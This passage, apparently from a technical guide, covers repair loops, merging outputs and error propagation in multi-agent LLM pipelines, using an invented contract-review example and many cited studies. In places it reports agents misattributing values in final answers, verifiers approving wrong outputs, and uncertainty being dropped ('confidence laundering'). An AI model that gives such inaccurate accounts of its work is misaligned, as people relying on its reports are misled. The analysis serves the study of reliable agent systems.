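| Mistral-7B, altered text | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered text | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

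In the second row, VRR-Stop beat five compulsory repairs by 60.6 percentage points and averaged 0.72 repairs. But compulsory repair is a weak baseline when the repairing model has the wrong problem. A plain loop that stopped at a majority of approvals scored 69.0%, and the 2.2-point gain over no repair could be due to chance. With the original text, VRR-Stop stopped too early and scored three points below five compulsory repairs.

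The rule failed badly with Llama-3-8B because that model was almost useless as a verifier, approving 39% of the correct answers and 36% of the wrong ones. Its votes contained so little information that the estimated error rates were far off, and the loop kept repairing correct answers. The keep-best fallback prevented nearly all of the damage. A company that hasn't measured its verifier's accuracy should start with a similarly cautious rule, such as keeping the old record unless the new one is clearly better supported.

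A repair loop can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that gets more approval votes. In one maths problem, the correct answer of $75 got only four of eight votes. The repair used an altered copy of the problem, in which "every 10 minutes" had been changed to "every 17 minutes", and its wrong answer of $40 got six. Across 500 problems in this setting, the loop spoiled a correct answer at some point in 55% of them, and a majority of votes approved 24% of those harmful repairs. The alteration was artificial, but a worker on a contract task could get the 2019 draft for a repair while the verifier has the signed 2023 version. The manager should record which file each call receives and reject any repair based on a different file from the verifier's.

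The model also overestimates accuracy over many rounds because it keeps α fixed. With the original problem text, repairs fixed 41.5% of the wrong answers in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were gone. Using the first-round rates, the equation predicts that 94% of the answers would be correct after five rounds, but only 87.5% were.

### The cost for 40 workers

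In the invented pipeline, each of the 40 workers returns a correct batch with probability 0.97. Suppose the verifier detects every bad batch, each repair succeeds 80% of the time, and no repair spoils a good batch. After one round, a batch is still bad with probability 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the chance that all 40 are right is 0.994^40, or 0.79. After two rounds, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95.

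The first repair round needs 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 extra calls on average, and the second needs 0.24, because only a fifth of the repairs fail. Each call uses about 41,500 input tokens, including the brief and all five contracts.

| Repair rounds | All 40 right, every failure detected | All 40 right, 60% of failures detected | Extra calls, every failure detected | Extra tokens, every failure detected |
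|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 1.20 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 62,000 |

If the verifier detects only 60% of the failures, 1.2% of all batches are bad and never go to repair. The chance that all 40 are right then can't exceed 0.988^40, or 0.62, however many rounds the manager runs. This limit assumes the verifier detects every failed repair. If it misses failed repairs as often as failed first attempts, the limit is 0.58. Raising detection from 60% to 90% would raise the limit from 0.62 to 0.89.

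With full detection, the manager can also list every batch that is still bad after the last round, and a person can read those contracts. With 60% detection, the manager can't list them all, because most of the remaining errors are in batches that passed.

Two repair rounds add about 60,000 tokens to the 1.66 million that the workers use, or less than 4%. Finding the failures takes far more, because a verifier that reads every contract uses another 1.6 million tokens, plus nearly 60,000 to recheck the repaired batches. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the good batches, the first round needs about two extra repair calls, more than the real failures require. Sending only the rejected contract instead of the whole batch would cut a repair call to 9,500 tokens.

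Repair rounds increase waiting time much faster than token use. Suppose a worker takes two minutes, a verifier takes one, and at most 16 calls run at a time. The 40 workers run in three waves and take six minutes, and the verifiers take another three. A repair round adds three minutes, two for the repair and one for the check, even if only one batch needs repair. Two rounds extend the run from nine minutes to 15. About 70% of runs need the first round and 21% need the second, so the average delay is just under three minutes. With `pipeline()`, a batch from the first wave can go through repair while later batches are still waiting to start, which avoids some of the delay.

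A cap of two rounds looks reasonable under these assumptions, but the constant 80% success rate is doubtful because some problems, such as an unreadable scan, will fail in every round. If the second round fixes only 30% of what remains, the chance that all 40 batches are right is 0.85 instead of 0.95. About one run in six would then leave a batch for a person to read, which costs less than a long series of repairs that are unlikely to work.

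## Merging the workers' outputs

After the last repair round, the manager has a set of accepted records and perhaps a short list of unresolved contracts. Merging can still introduce errors, even when the records are correct, because it involves choosing which records belong together, which value to keep when two disagree, and which details to include in the final text. Code makes these choices by fixed rules. A model can write one text from many records, but its choices are harder to check.

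### Merging by code

For the invented contracts, code could build the table in five steps:

1. Create one empty row for each contract on the company's list.
2. Join each record to its row by contract number.
3. Set aside every contract that has no record or more than one.
4. Group the contracts by supplier.
5. Calculate the totals, and count how many contracts supplied a value for each.

Because the rows come from the company's list, a contract that reconciliation found missing still has a row. The second and third steps take only a few lines:

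```python
def merge(expected, records):
    rows = {number: [] for number in expected}
    for record in records:
        rows[record["contract_number"]].append(record)
    merged = {n: found[0] for n, found in rows.items() if len(found) == 1}
    unresolved = {n: found for n, found in rows.items() if len(found) != 1}
    return merged, unresolved
```

The program stops with an error if a record has a number that isn't on the list. If there are two records for contract 33, both go into `unresolved` so that neither overwrites the other. If they agree in every field and come from two attempts at the same contract, code can safely keep one.

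### Merging by a model

The company needs only code to list the contracts that expire this quarter. It needs a model when the result depends on what the records mean together, such as a two-page summary of its exposure or a judgment on whether an "exit charge" and a "termination fee" are the same kind of term.

A merge by a model could work like this:

1. Code merges the records into a table and calculates every total.
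2. The manager gives the model the table, the totals and the list of unresolved contracts.
3. The model lists the points on which the records agree, the contradictions, and the important facts that appear in only one record.
4. It writes the text and puts a contract number after each statement.
5. Code compares the figures in the text with the table, and a verifier looks for important facts that have dropped out.

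The three lists come from *MAVEN* (2026), a multi-agent system with a prompt for merging several drafts into one. The prompt lets the model either state a contradiction or "choose the side with stronger evidence". For contracts, choosing a side is risky unless the model also has to report what it rejected.

The contract numbers matter because models sometimes attach a fact to the wrong item. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested four models as shopping, airline, telecom and retail agents. In all 16 combinations of model and agent type, some final answers gave the chosen product or account a value that its own evidence didn't support, and the share of runs with such an error ranged from 0.4% to 54.1%. For two of the models, every such error in telecom was a value that belonged to something else. In shopping, most were requirements from the user's request that the agent reported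 as features of the product. A summary of contracts could similarly give contract 34 the notice period of contract 33, or report 90 days for every contract because the question was about 90-day notice periods.

Checking whether the agent completed its task doesn't catch these errors. Between 29.6% and 55.6% of the shopping runs that completed the task correctly contained one, although the researchers had deliberately included many faulty runs in that set. Their correction method looks up the value in the evidence for the chosen product and either replaces the claim or deletes it. It reduced the share of affected shopping runs from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers had 80.7% as many claims as the originals. The researchers measured this drop mainly with their own detector, which reads the model's internal states. If each statement in the contract pipeline has a contract number, code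 can look up the figure in the right row without such a detector.

A model may also struggle to merge many texts at once. *IOAgent* (2026), a system that diagnoses slow data access on supercomputers, merges summaries in pairs, along with their references, because the models in its tests couldn't reliably merge more than two. Merging 40 contract batches this way would take 39 calls in six rounds, and a detail from worker 1 could be rewritten six times and might be lost each time. Newer models can probably merge more at once. The company could also avoid repeated rewriting by using code to group the records by subject, then asking a model to write one section per group directly from the records.

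An LLM can also merge the same texts differently each time. *S-Bus* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini merge 45 pairs of conflicting text changes twice with the same prompt. In two-thirds of cases, the two results had a word overlap below 0.6, where 1 would mean the same set of words. Different wording can still express the same facts, and the test used one small model and one prompt. But the variation is a good reason to keep the records after the merge, so that the company can check any version of the text against them.

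### The fields a merge needs

The schema for contract records needs a few more fields if later steps are to check the merge. This invented record shows them for the notice period:

```json
{
  "contract_number": 33,
  "amends": null,
  "supplier": "Nordwind Logistik GmbH",
  "supplier_id": "HRB 20417",
  "notice_period": {
    "quote": "Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' notice.",
    "clause": "9",
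    "status": "found",
    "days": 30,
    "caveat": "Clause 9 refers to a schedule that is not attached."
  },
  "source": {"file": "033.pdf", "signed": "2023-04-12"},
  "run": {"worker": 7, "attempt": 2}
}
```

Provenance fields record where a value came from. Code should fill in the file name, the worker and the attempt, because it already has them and a model could copy them wrongly.

### Two names for one supplier

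Suppose worker 7 writes "Nordwind Logistik GmbH" and worker 23 writes "Nordwind Logistics" for the same supplier. The table then lists two suppliers with three contracts each, and the company underestimates how much it depends on one firm. Code can find such cases by looking for registration numbers that appear with two names, and for similar names in records that lack a number. Each record therefore needs the name as the contract gives it and, if possible, the registration number or address.

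*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) matched names on a much larger scale. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and the links in each article supplied subjects for new ones. Code first removed differences in punctuation and capitals, so that "U.S." and "US" became the same key. If a new name was still close in meaning to an existing one, a model compared the opening words of the two entries and decided whether they described the same thing. This merged 527,469 variant names, including 1,814 for the University of Oxford. In a sample checked by hand, fewer than 2% of the mergers were debatable.

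The method wrongly merges different things that have exactly the same name. If one article links to Dresden in Germany and another to an American town, both as "Dresden", the code merges them before the model can compare them. It would also merge two suppliers called "Delta Services", so code should list every name that appears with two registration numbers.

If the comparing model fails to answer, LLMpedia treats the new name as a duplicate and drops it. That does little harm to an encyclopedia, since a later article can propose the subject again. A contract pipeline should instead keep the two suppliers separate and add the pair to a list for review. It should also keep the original names beside the standard one, so someone can undo a wrong match.

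### Two records for one contract

LLMpedia's workers ran in parallel, so two of them could submit the same subject at almost the same moment. The program checked whether the subject's key was free and claimed it in a single indivisible step, so one worker succeeded and the other's submission was silently dropped. These collisions removed 2.3% of the accepted subjects (about 25,000) in the GPT-5-mini run, and 0.2% and 0.3% in runs with two other models.

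Dropping one copy is usually correct for an encyclopedia, because each submission is only the name of a subject to write about, and keeping both would produce two articles on the same thing. The exception is again two different subjects with identical names. A contract record has content of its own, so under the same rule the dropped record might hold the better reading or, if its number is wrong, be the only record of another contract.

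Code can expose such a loss by counting the records before and after it stores them and refusing to write to an occupied row. When it finds a row occupied, it needs the worker, attempt and file for both records to tell a repeated attempt from a wrong number. LLMpedia claims a key only after a subject has passed the last check, because an earlier claim would block the subject permanently if it then failed that check. Likewise, the contract pipeline should mark contract 33 as finished only when its record has passed every check.

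Workers that update a shared table can also overwrite each other's changes. Suppose worker 7 corrects the supplier's name in row 33 while worker 23 changes the notice period, and each saves the whole row. The later save restores the old value of the field that the other worker changed. To prevent this, each save includes the version number of the row the worker read, and code rejects the save if the row has changed since. In *S-Bus*, this kind of check caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded. The median time was 2.4 seconds including the retry, compared with 4.4 seconds when the model merged the changes.

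A version check also rejects harmless overlaps. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes letting an agent decide whether another agent's change affects anything its plan depends on, and dismiss the conflict if it doesn't. For contract rows, it is simpler to have each worker save only the fields it changed.

### Conflicts settled without a trace

The records for contract 33 and its amendment, document 112, give notice periods of 30 and 90 days, and both are correct readings. If the merge script keeps the last record it receives for each contract, the value in the table depends on arrival order and may change between runs. A model doing the merge might choose 90 for a good reason, or 30 because that record looks more complete, and the finished text may not mention the other value.

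Before the merge, code can list every field on which two records for the same agreement disagree. After the merge, each entry must have a decision that states the chosen value, the rejected value and the reason. These decisions require the signing date, the quote and the number of the contract that a document amends. A rule such as "a signed amendment replaces the clause it names" can settle most cases automatically, provided code logs each one.

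Early choices can also affect later searches. *IterSynth* (2026), a web search system that keeps a running summary of its findings, sometimes accepted a wrong source that looked authoritative when search results conflicted. Later rounds then tended to look for support for the wrong claim. The paper suggests checking explicitly for contradictions and re-examining the sources when new evidence conflicts with the summary. In other cases, the summary recorded two correct facts but not how they were related. A summary that mentions contract 33 and document 112 without saying that one amends the other would have the same fault.

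ReadingMachine, the system that Morrissey used to summarise claims about industrial policy, includes a "Conflicts" category in its list of themes if the documents contain incompatible claims. Trade-offs and differences of emphasis don't count as conflicts. The category exists because models tend to understate disagreement when they summarise.

### Caveats that disappear

A caveat is easy to lose because usually only one worker reports it. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta et al., 2026) describes a team in which one agent specifies a verified software image and another specifies a different one. The agent that combines their work produces a valid configuration file that omits the verified image. Across 900 tasks with four small models, the arrangement of the agents explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far a marked piece of information travelled. Losses were higher where several agents'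 outputs were combined than in a simple chain. The researchers designed each task for a particular arrangement, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the effect.

Doubts can also disappear before the merge begins. A field containing 90 looks equally certain whether the clause was clear or the worker hesitated between two readings. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in a position paper, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which predicted uncertainty better than a score or a written note in a small test with Qwen-1.5B. A company that uses a hosted model generally can't access this state, but according to the paper, scores and notes are still useful when a risk is simple to describe, such as "Clause 9 refers to a schedule that is not attached."

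The record therefore needs a separate caveat field. Code can number each caveat, and the manager can ask a model which numbered caveats the merged text includes. If the model doesn't return a caveat's number, that caveat is missing from the text. ReadingMachine uses this method for all its claims.

### How ReadingMachine recovers lost findings

Morrissey calls a claim an orphan if the system assigned it to a theme but the theme's summary doesn't include it. The system looks for orphans after it writes each summary:

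1. It sends a model the summary and a batch of the claims assigned to that theme.
2. The model identifies the claims that the summary represents in substance.
3. Every other claim in the batch counts as an orphan.
4. A model receives the orphans and the current summary, and rewrites the whole summary to include them. If there are too many orphans for one call, it does this batch by batch.
5. The system then revises the list of themes, assigns the claims again, writes new summaries and repeats the search, until the themes are stable.

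The model in the second step checks which claims are present, because models are better at that than at detecting what is absent. The prompt is strict, so a doubtful claim counts as missing, because a false alarm only uses some extra computing and may repeat a sentence, while a missing claim that goes undetected is left out of the summary.

Over five passes, the system found 14,008, 15,092, 15,318, 14,927 and 15,657 orphans (claims missing from the summaries) among 17,752 claims, some of which belonged to several themes. These counts don't measure how much the summaries lost, because the strict test counts a claim as missing even if the summary absorbed it into a more general statement. Each pass also writes new summaries from the claims, which discards the previous pass's insertions. If a theme has more than about 70,000 words of claims, the first draft uses only a random sample and leaves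 the rest for the orphan search to recover.

Morrissey hasn't measured how many reinserted claims survive in the final text. An optional last pass that removes repetition could delete some of them, especially the most recently reinserted ones. A company using this method should repeat the search for missing claims after the final edit. If there are a few dozen caveats, it could also have the model return each missing one as a patch.

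### A partial result presented as the whole

Suppose the merged table has 195 records, and the summary reads "Our contracts require an average of 61 days' notice." The average may be correct for those records, but the reader will assume it covers all 200 contracts. Code should attach a count to each total or average, such as "based on 187 of 200 contracts", and check that the count appears in the text. It can get the count from the `status` fields and the rows kept for failed contracts.

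The reason a value is missing also matters. Suppose 180 contracts have a liability cap, 12 have none and 8 are unresolved. If code adds up the caps and treats every gap as zero, the 12 contracts without a cap add nothing to the total, although liability under them may be unlimited. The report should list those 12 separately from the 8 unresolved contracts.

A model merging workers' outputs can also apply a statement to items it doesn't cover. If worker 7 writes "none of the contracts renews automatically" about its five contracts, a model merging 40 such notes could turn this into a claim about all the company's contracts. Workers should therefore list the contract numbers each general statement covers, so that code can compare them with the contract numbers listed for the merged claim.

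### Merging changes to shared code

Merging is harder when agents write software together, because they change the same files. Anthropic studied this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and shared a forum and a code repository with the rest of its group. The researchers measured what share of the proposed changes the agents merged, and how much of the files a typical agent worked on other agents had written.

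Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes and closed few of them. The share of changes that were merged fell steeply as these groups grew. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while working on the same files relatively often. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

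Keeping to separate files is right for the contracts, where no worker needs another's records. But the parts of a program have to work together, even if different agents wrote them. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of two changes to a price service. One agent adds a cache, a store of recently used prices, and clears it in the existing update function. Another adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Both changes pass their tests, and they merge without a conflict because they edit different lines. But the bulk update doesn't clear the cache, so after it changes a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100.

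It is unclear how often this happens. The researchers found only one such failure in 834 runs on pairs of changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted, probably because review had removed the incompatibilities. When they deliberately changed functions that an agent was about to use, 105 of 108 runs failed. Giving the agent a short, accurate message about the other change prevented failure in 82% of the runs. Agents working at the same time would rarely have such a complete message, because the other change would still be unfinished.

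Another approach is to test combinations of edits before accepting them. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) describes a program that should apply a discount once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module, another adds it to the checkout module, and a third fixes the receipt. Tested alone, the edits improve the program's score by 2, 2 and 1 points. All three together improve it by only 1, because the program now applies the discount twice. The pricing and receipt edits together improve it by 3, the best possible result.

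Their method tests each edit alone on the same starting version. It then uses a map of which modules affect the same tests to sort the edits into groups whose members can't interfere with each other. Within a group, the separate gains add up exactly. If two groups cover all the edits, their gains add up to the total gain, so the better group provides at least half of it. Because some edits help each other, the method also tests all the edits together and keeps that version if it scores higher.

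Of 28 runs on small repair tasks, 11 had conflicting edits in the first round. The table shows how many runs ended with a program that passed every test.

| Method | Runs with a conflict (11) | Runs without a conflict (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply every edit | 0 | 17 |
| Apply every edit only if the combined result improves | 1 | 17 |
| Test edits alone and merge a compatible group | 11 | 17 |
| One agent does the whole task | 11 | 17 |

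The single agent matched the best merging method on these tasks and, with the smaller of the two models, did so at about a quarter of the input cost. On programs with 32 modules, the parallel agents needed an estimated 4.1 minutes instead of 15.3, at twice the input cost. That estimate excludes the time to run the tests. If each round of tests took five minutes, the parallel agents would finish only 1.32 times as fast.

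## How errors reach the final result

Suppose worker 7 misreads the end date of contract 32 as 30 June 2029 instead of 30 June 2027, and no check catches it. The harm depends on how the date is used next. If it goes into a table, the error stays in one row. If it feeds a summary or another worker's task, it can cause further errors even when every later step is carried out correctly.

### One wrong date in three structures

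When code only lists the 200 records, the error in row 32 doesn't affect the other 199. At the hypothetical accuracy of 99.4% per contract, a run has 1.2 wrong records on average. More contracts would produce more wrong records, but their average share would stay at 0.6%.

An error in one record affects some conclusions drawn from all the records more than others. The two-year error moves the average end date by less than four days. But if contract 32 is the only large contract that ends in 2027, the error could lead to a false claim in the summary that no large contract ends that year, and the reader would have no reason to check row 32.

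In a chain, each call builds on the one before. A second worker uses the end date and the 90-day notice period to calculate the last day for giving notice. A third schedules a contract review three months before that day, and a fourth writes the budget. The correct last day for notice is 1 April 2027, but the chain produces 1 April 2029. The review is scheduled for January 2029, after the contract has renewed automatically because nobody objected. Checking the later workers' arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the end date.

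### How much parallel work multiplies failures

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the failure rate of a divided task when any surviving error spoils the result. If *n* workers each fail independently with probability *p*, the chance of a spoiled result is at most *np*, which is *n* times one worker's failure rate. If a manager detects each error with probability *d*, each worker leaves an undetected error with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the bound falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times one worker's failure rate.

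If 40 workers each fail 3% of the time, about 70% of runs contain an error, which is 23 times one worker's failure rate. A manager that detects 60% of the errors lowers the factor to about 13. These factors apply to a conclusion that depends on all 200 records, but not to the plain list, where the share of wrong rows is the same with one worker or 40.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the Google and MIT study of 260 configurations, also measured error amplification. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and their outputs were only concatenated. Centralised teams had a manager that directed the workers and checked their results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated one another. Hybrid teams had both a manager and direct contact between workers. The failure ratios in the table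 are calculated from the success rates.

| Architecture | Amplification in the traces | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |

The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It doesn't mean there were 17 times as many wrong answers. The main tests used at most four agents, so under the bound above, the failure rate couldn't have risen more than fourfold. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply an even smaller increase.

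Amplification did not significantly predict success once other features of the teams were accounted for. This test was weak because each architecture had a single amplification value for all its tasks and models. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, on these tasks, agents whose outputs nobody compared did worse than a single agent, and that a checking manager brought the team back to about the single agent's level.

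The manager in a centralised team can notice forgotten facts and contradictions because it sees several outputs side by side. Centralised teams forgot an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. However, rounding and conversion errors were more common in hybrid teams (26.4%) than in single agents (20.9% to 24.1%), as agents passed slightly wrong numbers to one another.

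### What later calls correct, and what they lose

Errors don't always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less factual support.

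In the three-model chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The table shows what happened to individual claims from one model to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It came closer to the facts | 19.4% |
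| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was right, and the next model distorted or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed | 1.6% |

Deletion helps explain why both scores fell, because it reduces the number of unsupported claims but may also remove true ones. A single call that could look up documents left more unsupported claims than the chain did, but had higher factual accuracy, at 0.815.

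The chain probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The averages by model are identical to the averages by position, so GPT-5.3 must always have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims. A separate test of six orders helps distinguish the two effects. When GPT-5.3 came last, its answers scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.417 when it worked alone. This suggests that a little over half of the improvement comes from seeing earlier answers.

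The contract chain is less likely to correct itself than the photosynthesis chain, because the three models' training covered photosynthesis but not the end date of contract 32. A later worker that receives only "30 June 2029" has nothing to check it against. If it also received the clause, it might catch the error, though it may not compare the two. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain that produced a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

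### How many findings reach the top

Correct findings can also get lost on the way up. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculates how many reach the final answer when agents pass summaries upwards through several tiers. The calculation has five steps:

1. The task has *N* separate findings, such as a fact from a file. An agent that receives *b* items keeps each one in its summary with probability *r*(*b*).
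2. That probability falls as more items compete for attention: *r*(*b*) = *C* × *b*^(−δ). *C* is the chance that a single item survives one summary, and δ sets how quickly crowding lowers it.
3. One agent that reads everything has *b* = *N*, so it keeps *N* × *C* × *N*^(−δ) = *C* × *N*^(1−δ) findings.
4. With *k* tiers of equal width, each agent receives *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items, and a finding must survive *k* summaries. The number that reaches the top is *N* × (*C* × *b*^(−δ))^*k*. Since *b*^*k* = *N*, this equals *C*^*k* × *N*^(1−δ).
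5. A system with *k* tiers also has *k* − 1 levels of briefs. If an agent understands its brief with probability μ, each level multiplies the result by μ.

The expected number of findings that reach the top is therefore

Y = C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ)

The last factor is the same for any number of tiers. Adding tiers gives each agent a smaller context, which reduces crowding, but every finding has to get through more summaries, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Each added tier therefore multiplies the share of findings that arrive by *C* × μ. He measured *C* = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34, so an added tier keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or about 54%, of the findings that would otherwise arrive.

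For 200 findings, *N*^(1−δ) is about 33. One agent would deliver about 19 of the findings, and two tiers would deliver about 10. Arranging the two tiers as 14 groups of 14 or as 40 groups of five makes no difference, because the formula uses only the product of the two widths.

In this model, if an agent's chance of keeping an item is exactly 1/*b*, its summary holds one item on average, however many it receives. Any arrangement of agents then delivers one finding on average, whether the task has ten findings or a million.

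### How far to trust the 54%

He estimated δ from 600 runs of a research agent that searched the web and chose pages to read. For each of 98,768 search results, he looked at how many results the agent had already seen and whether it ever used the new one. To avoid confusing crowding with a lack of time, he grouped the results by how many chances the agent had left to read a page. With 12 to 25 chances left, the agent used 11.0% of the results that arrived when it had seen 5 to 15 others, but 4.1% of those that arrived when it had seen 120 to 250. The trend reversed slightly in the most crowded group.

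*C* comes only from steps in which the agent received search results and wrote its next turn, and He counted a result as kept if that turn mentioned the result's address or the distinctive words of its title. In 550 cases the search returned just one result, and the agent mentioned it 57.1% of the time.

This is a doubtful measure of what a summary loses, because it counts an irrelevant result that an agent rightly ignores as a lost finding. He acknowledges that *C* measures what agents carry forward, not what they could have carried. He also assumes that the same *C* applies at every tier, although a worker's finished report is very different from a search result. A single curve does not fit all the data either. Between about 5 and 41 results, the agent mentioned roughly a third of them regardless of the number, so most of the effect of crowding appeared later, as the context filled.

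He based the third constant, μ, on 1,012 logs of multi-agent runs in which annotators had marked whether agents misunderstood or ignored one another. He counted the briefs in each log and estimated that about one in 16 went off target. Only one of the five software frameworks in the logs gave clear evidence that failures rise with the number of briefs. Runs that go wrong also tend to loop and produce more briefs, which exaggerates the loss.

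The model doesn't fit the contract table, because each worker has to return a record for every contract and code copies every record into the table. For whole records, then, *C* = 1 and δ = 0, and the formula becomes Y = μ × 200, or 188 if one brief in 16 misfires. Reconciliation would find most of those losses. The model is more relevant to the open-ended `costly_terms` field, where a worker chooses what to report, and to a summary that an LLM writes from the records. He's own advice is to give each agent only as many items as it can summarise almost without loss.

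### What an added tier protects against

The case for adding tiers, according to He, is that they keep errors away from the manager. The manager's context lasts for the whole task, so a mistake that enters it can affect everything afterwards. If each item has a probability ε of being wrong, a single agent that reads *N* items has probability (1 − ε)^*N* of avoiding every error. With *k* tiers, the top agent reads only *N*^(1/*k*) summaries. For 200 findings and ε = 0.02, the probability of avoiding every error rises from about 2% with one tier to 75% with two.

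The improvement depends on the generous assumption that a summary of 14 findings has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. The justification given is that errors in a worker's context disappear when the worker finishes. That is true of a failed search or an abandoned guess, but not of the wrong end date, which worker 7 puts into its final record. If a summary is wrong whenever any of its 14 findings is wrong, the second tier offers no protection, and the probability of a correct final result falls back to 2%.

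He's model also treats any error as fatal, which he considers too harsh. In the model, the best number of tiers is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and only nine for 10^16. Token use is another reason to split a task. In the coding sessions He studied, an agent's token use grew faster than its number of turns. He calculates that two tiers deliver more findings than one for the same number of tokens once a task has more than about 400 findings.

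### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

The logs behind μ come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts the failures in 1,642 logs from seven frameworks into 14 types in three groups, which correspond to three places to check: the instructions, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists many of the types. The contract examples in the table are invented.

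| Group | Some of its failure types | Example in the contract pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task or the assigned role | Worker 7 returns notice periods for breach, which the brief excludes |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Worker 7 finds two end dates in contract 32 and reports only one |
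| Task verification | Stopping too early, approving a wrong output | The verifier compares the 2029 date with the worker's own notes and approves it |

Published figures for how common each group is are not directly comparable, because some are shares of failures and others are shares of runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.8% of failures to system design, 36.9% to misalignment and 21.3% to verification, based on an earlier set of more than 200 logs. In the larger set, 58.1%, 53.3% and 55.2% of runs had at least one failure of each respective kind. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one run can have several failures.

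According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST describes teams that share a manager and a workspace. The paper adds failures that arise when agents serve different people and hold private data. The contract workers belong to one company, so MAST's original groups of failures suit them well enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone won't remove these failures. Newer models may well make some of them rarer, but a model can't follow a definition that the brief leaves out.

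### Errors that start at the manager

An error in the brief reaches all 40 workers at once. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false statement spreads through a team. It represents the team as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. In each round, an agent that relies on the false statement may drop it, and an agent that doesn't may pick it up from any agent whose output it reads.

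Let *s* be the probability that an agent already relies on the statement, γ the chance that it drops it, and *f* the chance that it picks it up. In the next round, the probability is

(1 − γ)s + (1 − s)f

If each source that holds the error passes it on with probability β, independently of the others, an agent with *m* such sources picks it up with probability

f = 1 − (1 − β)^m

With β = 0.5, an agent's chance of adopting an error rises from 50% when one other agent passes it on to 87.5% when three do. The error is therefore more likely to spread when three agents agree on it, even if all three took it from the same place. Early on, an error spreads to more agents if β times a measure of how densely the agents are connected exceeds γ.

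Xie and colleagues planted a false statement in six agent frameworks and counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six, the statement eventually reached every agent, including in some teams with a reviewer. In the two frameworks with a central manager, an error that began at the manager reached every agent. An error that began at a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one and 15.9% in the other, because other workers could get it only through the manager.

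Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar contrast in final answers when they tested six kinds of workflow on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same false information. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it, evidently because the agents with correct information limited the damage.

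In the contracts example, the workers all share the brief. Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that its definition of "end date" is wrong in a way that spoils every record. The expected number of wrong records from that cause is 0.05 × 200 = 10, compared with 1.2 from the workers' separate misreadings.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

Yu and colleagues also built a model, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), that predicts how strongly an error will change a team's final output. They ran each workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error in the input. Another model compared the two runs and scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, separately for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance.

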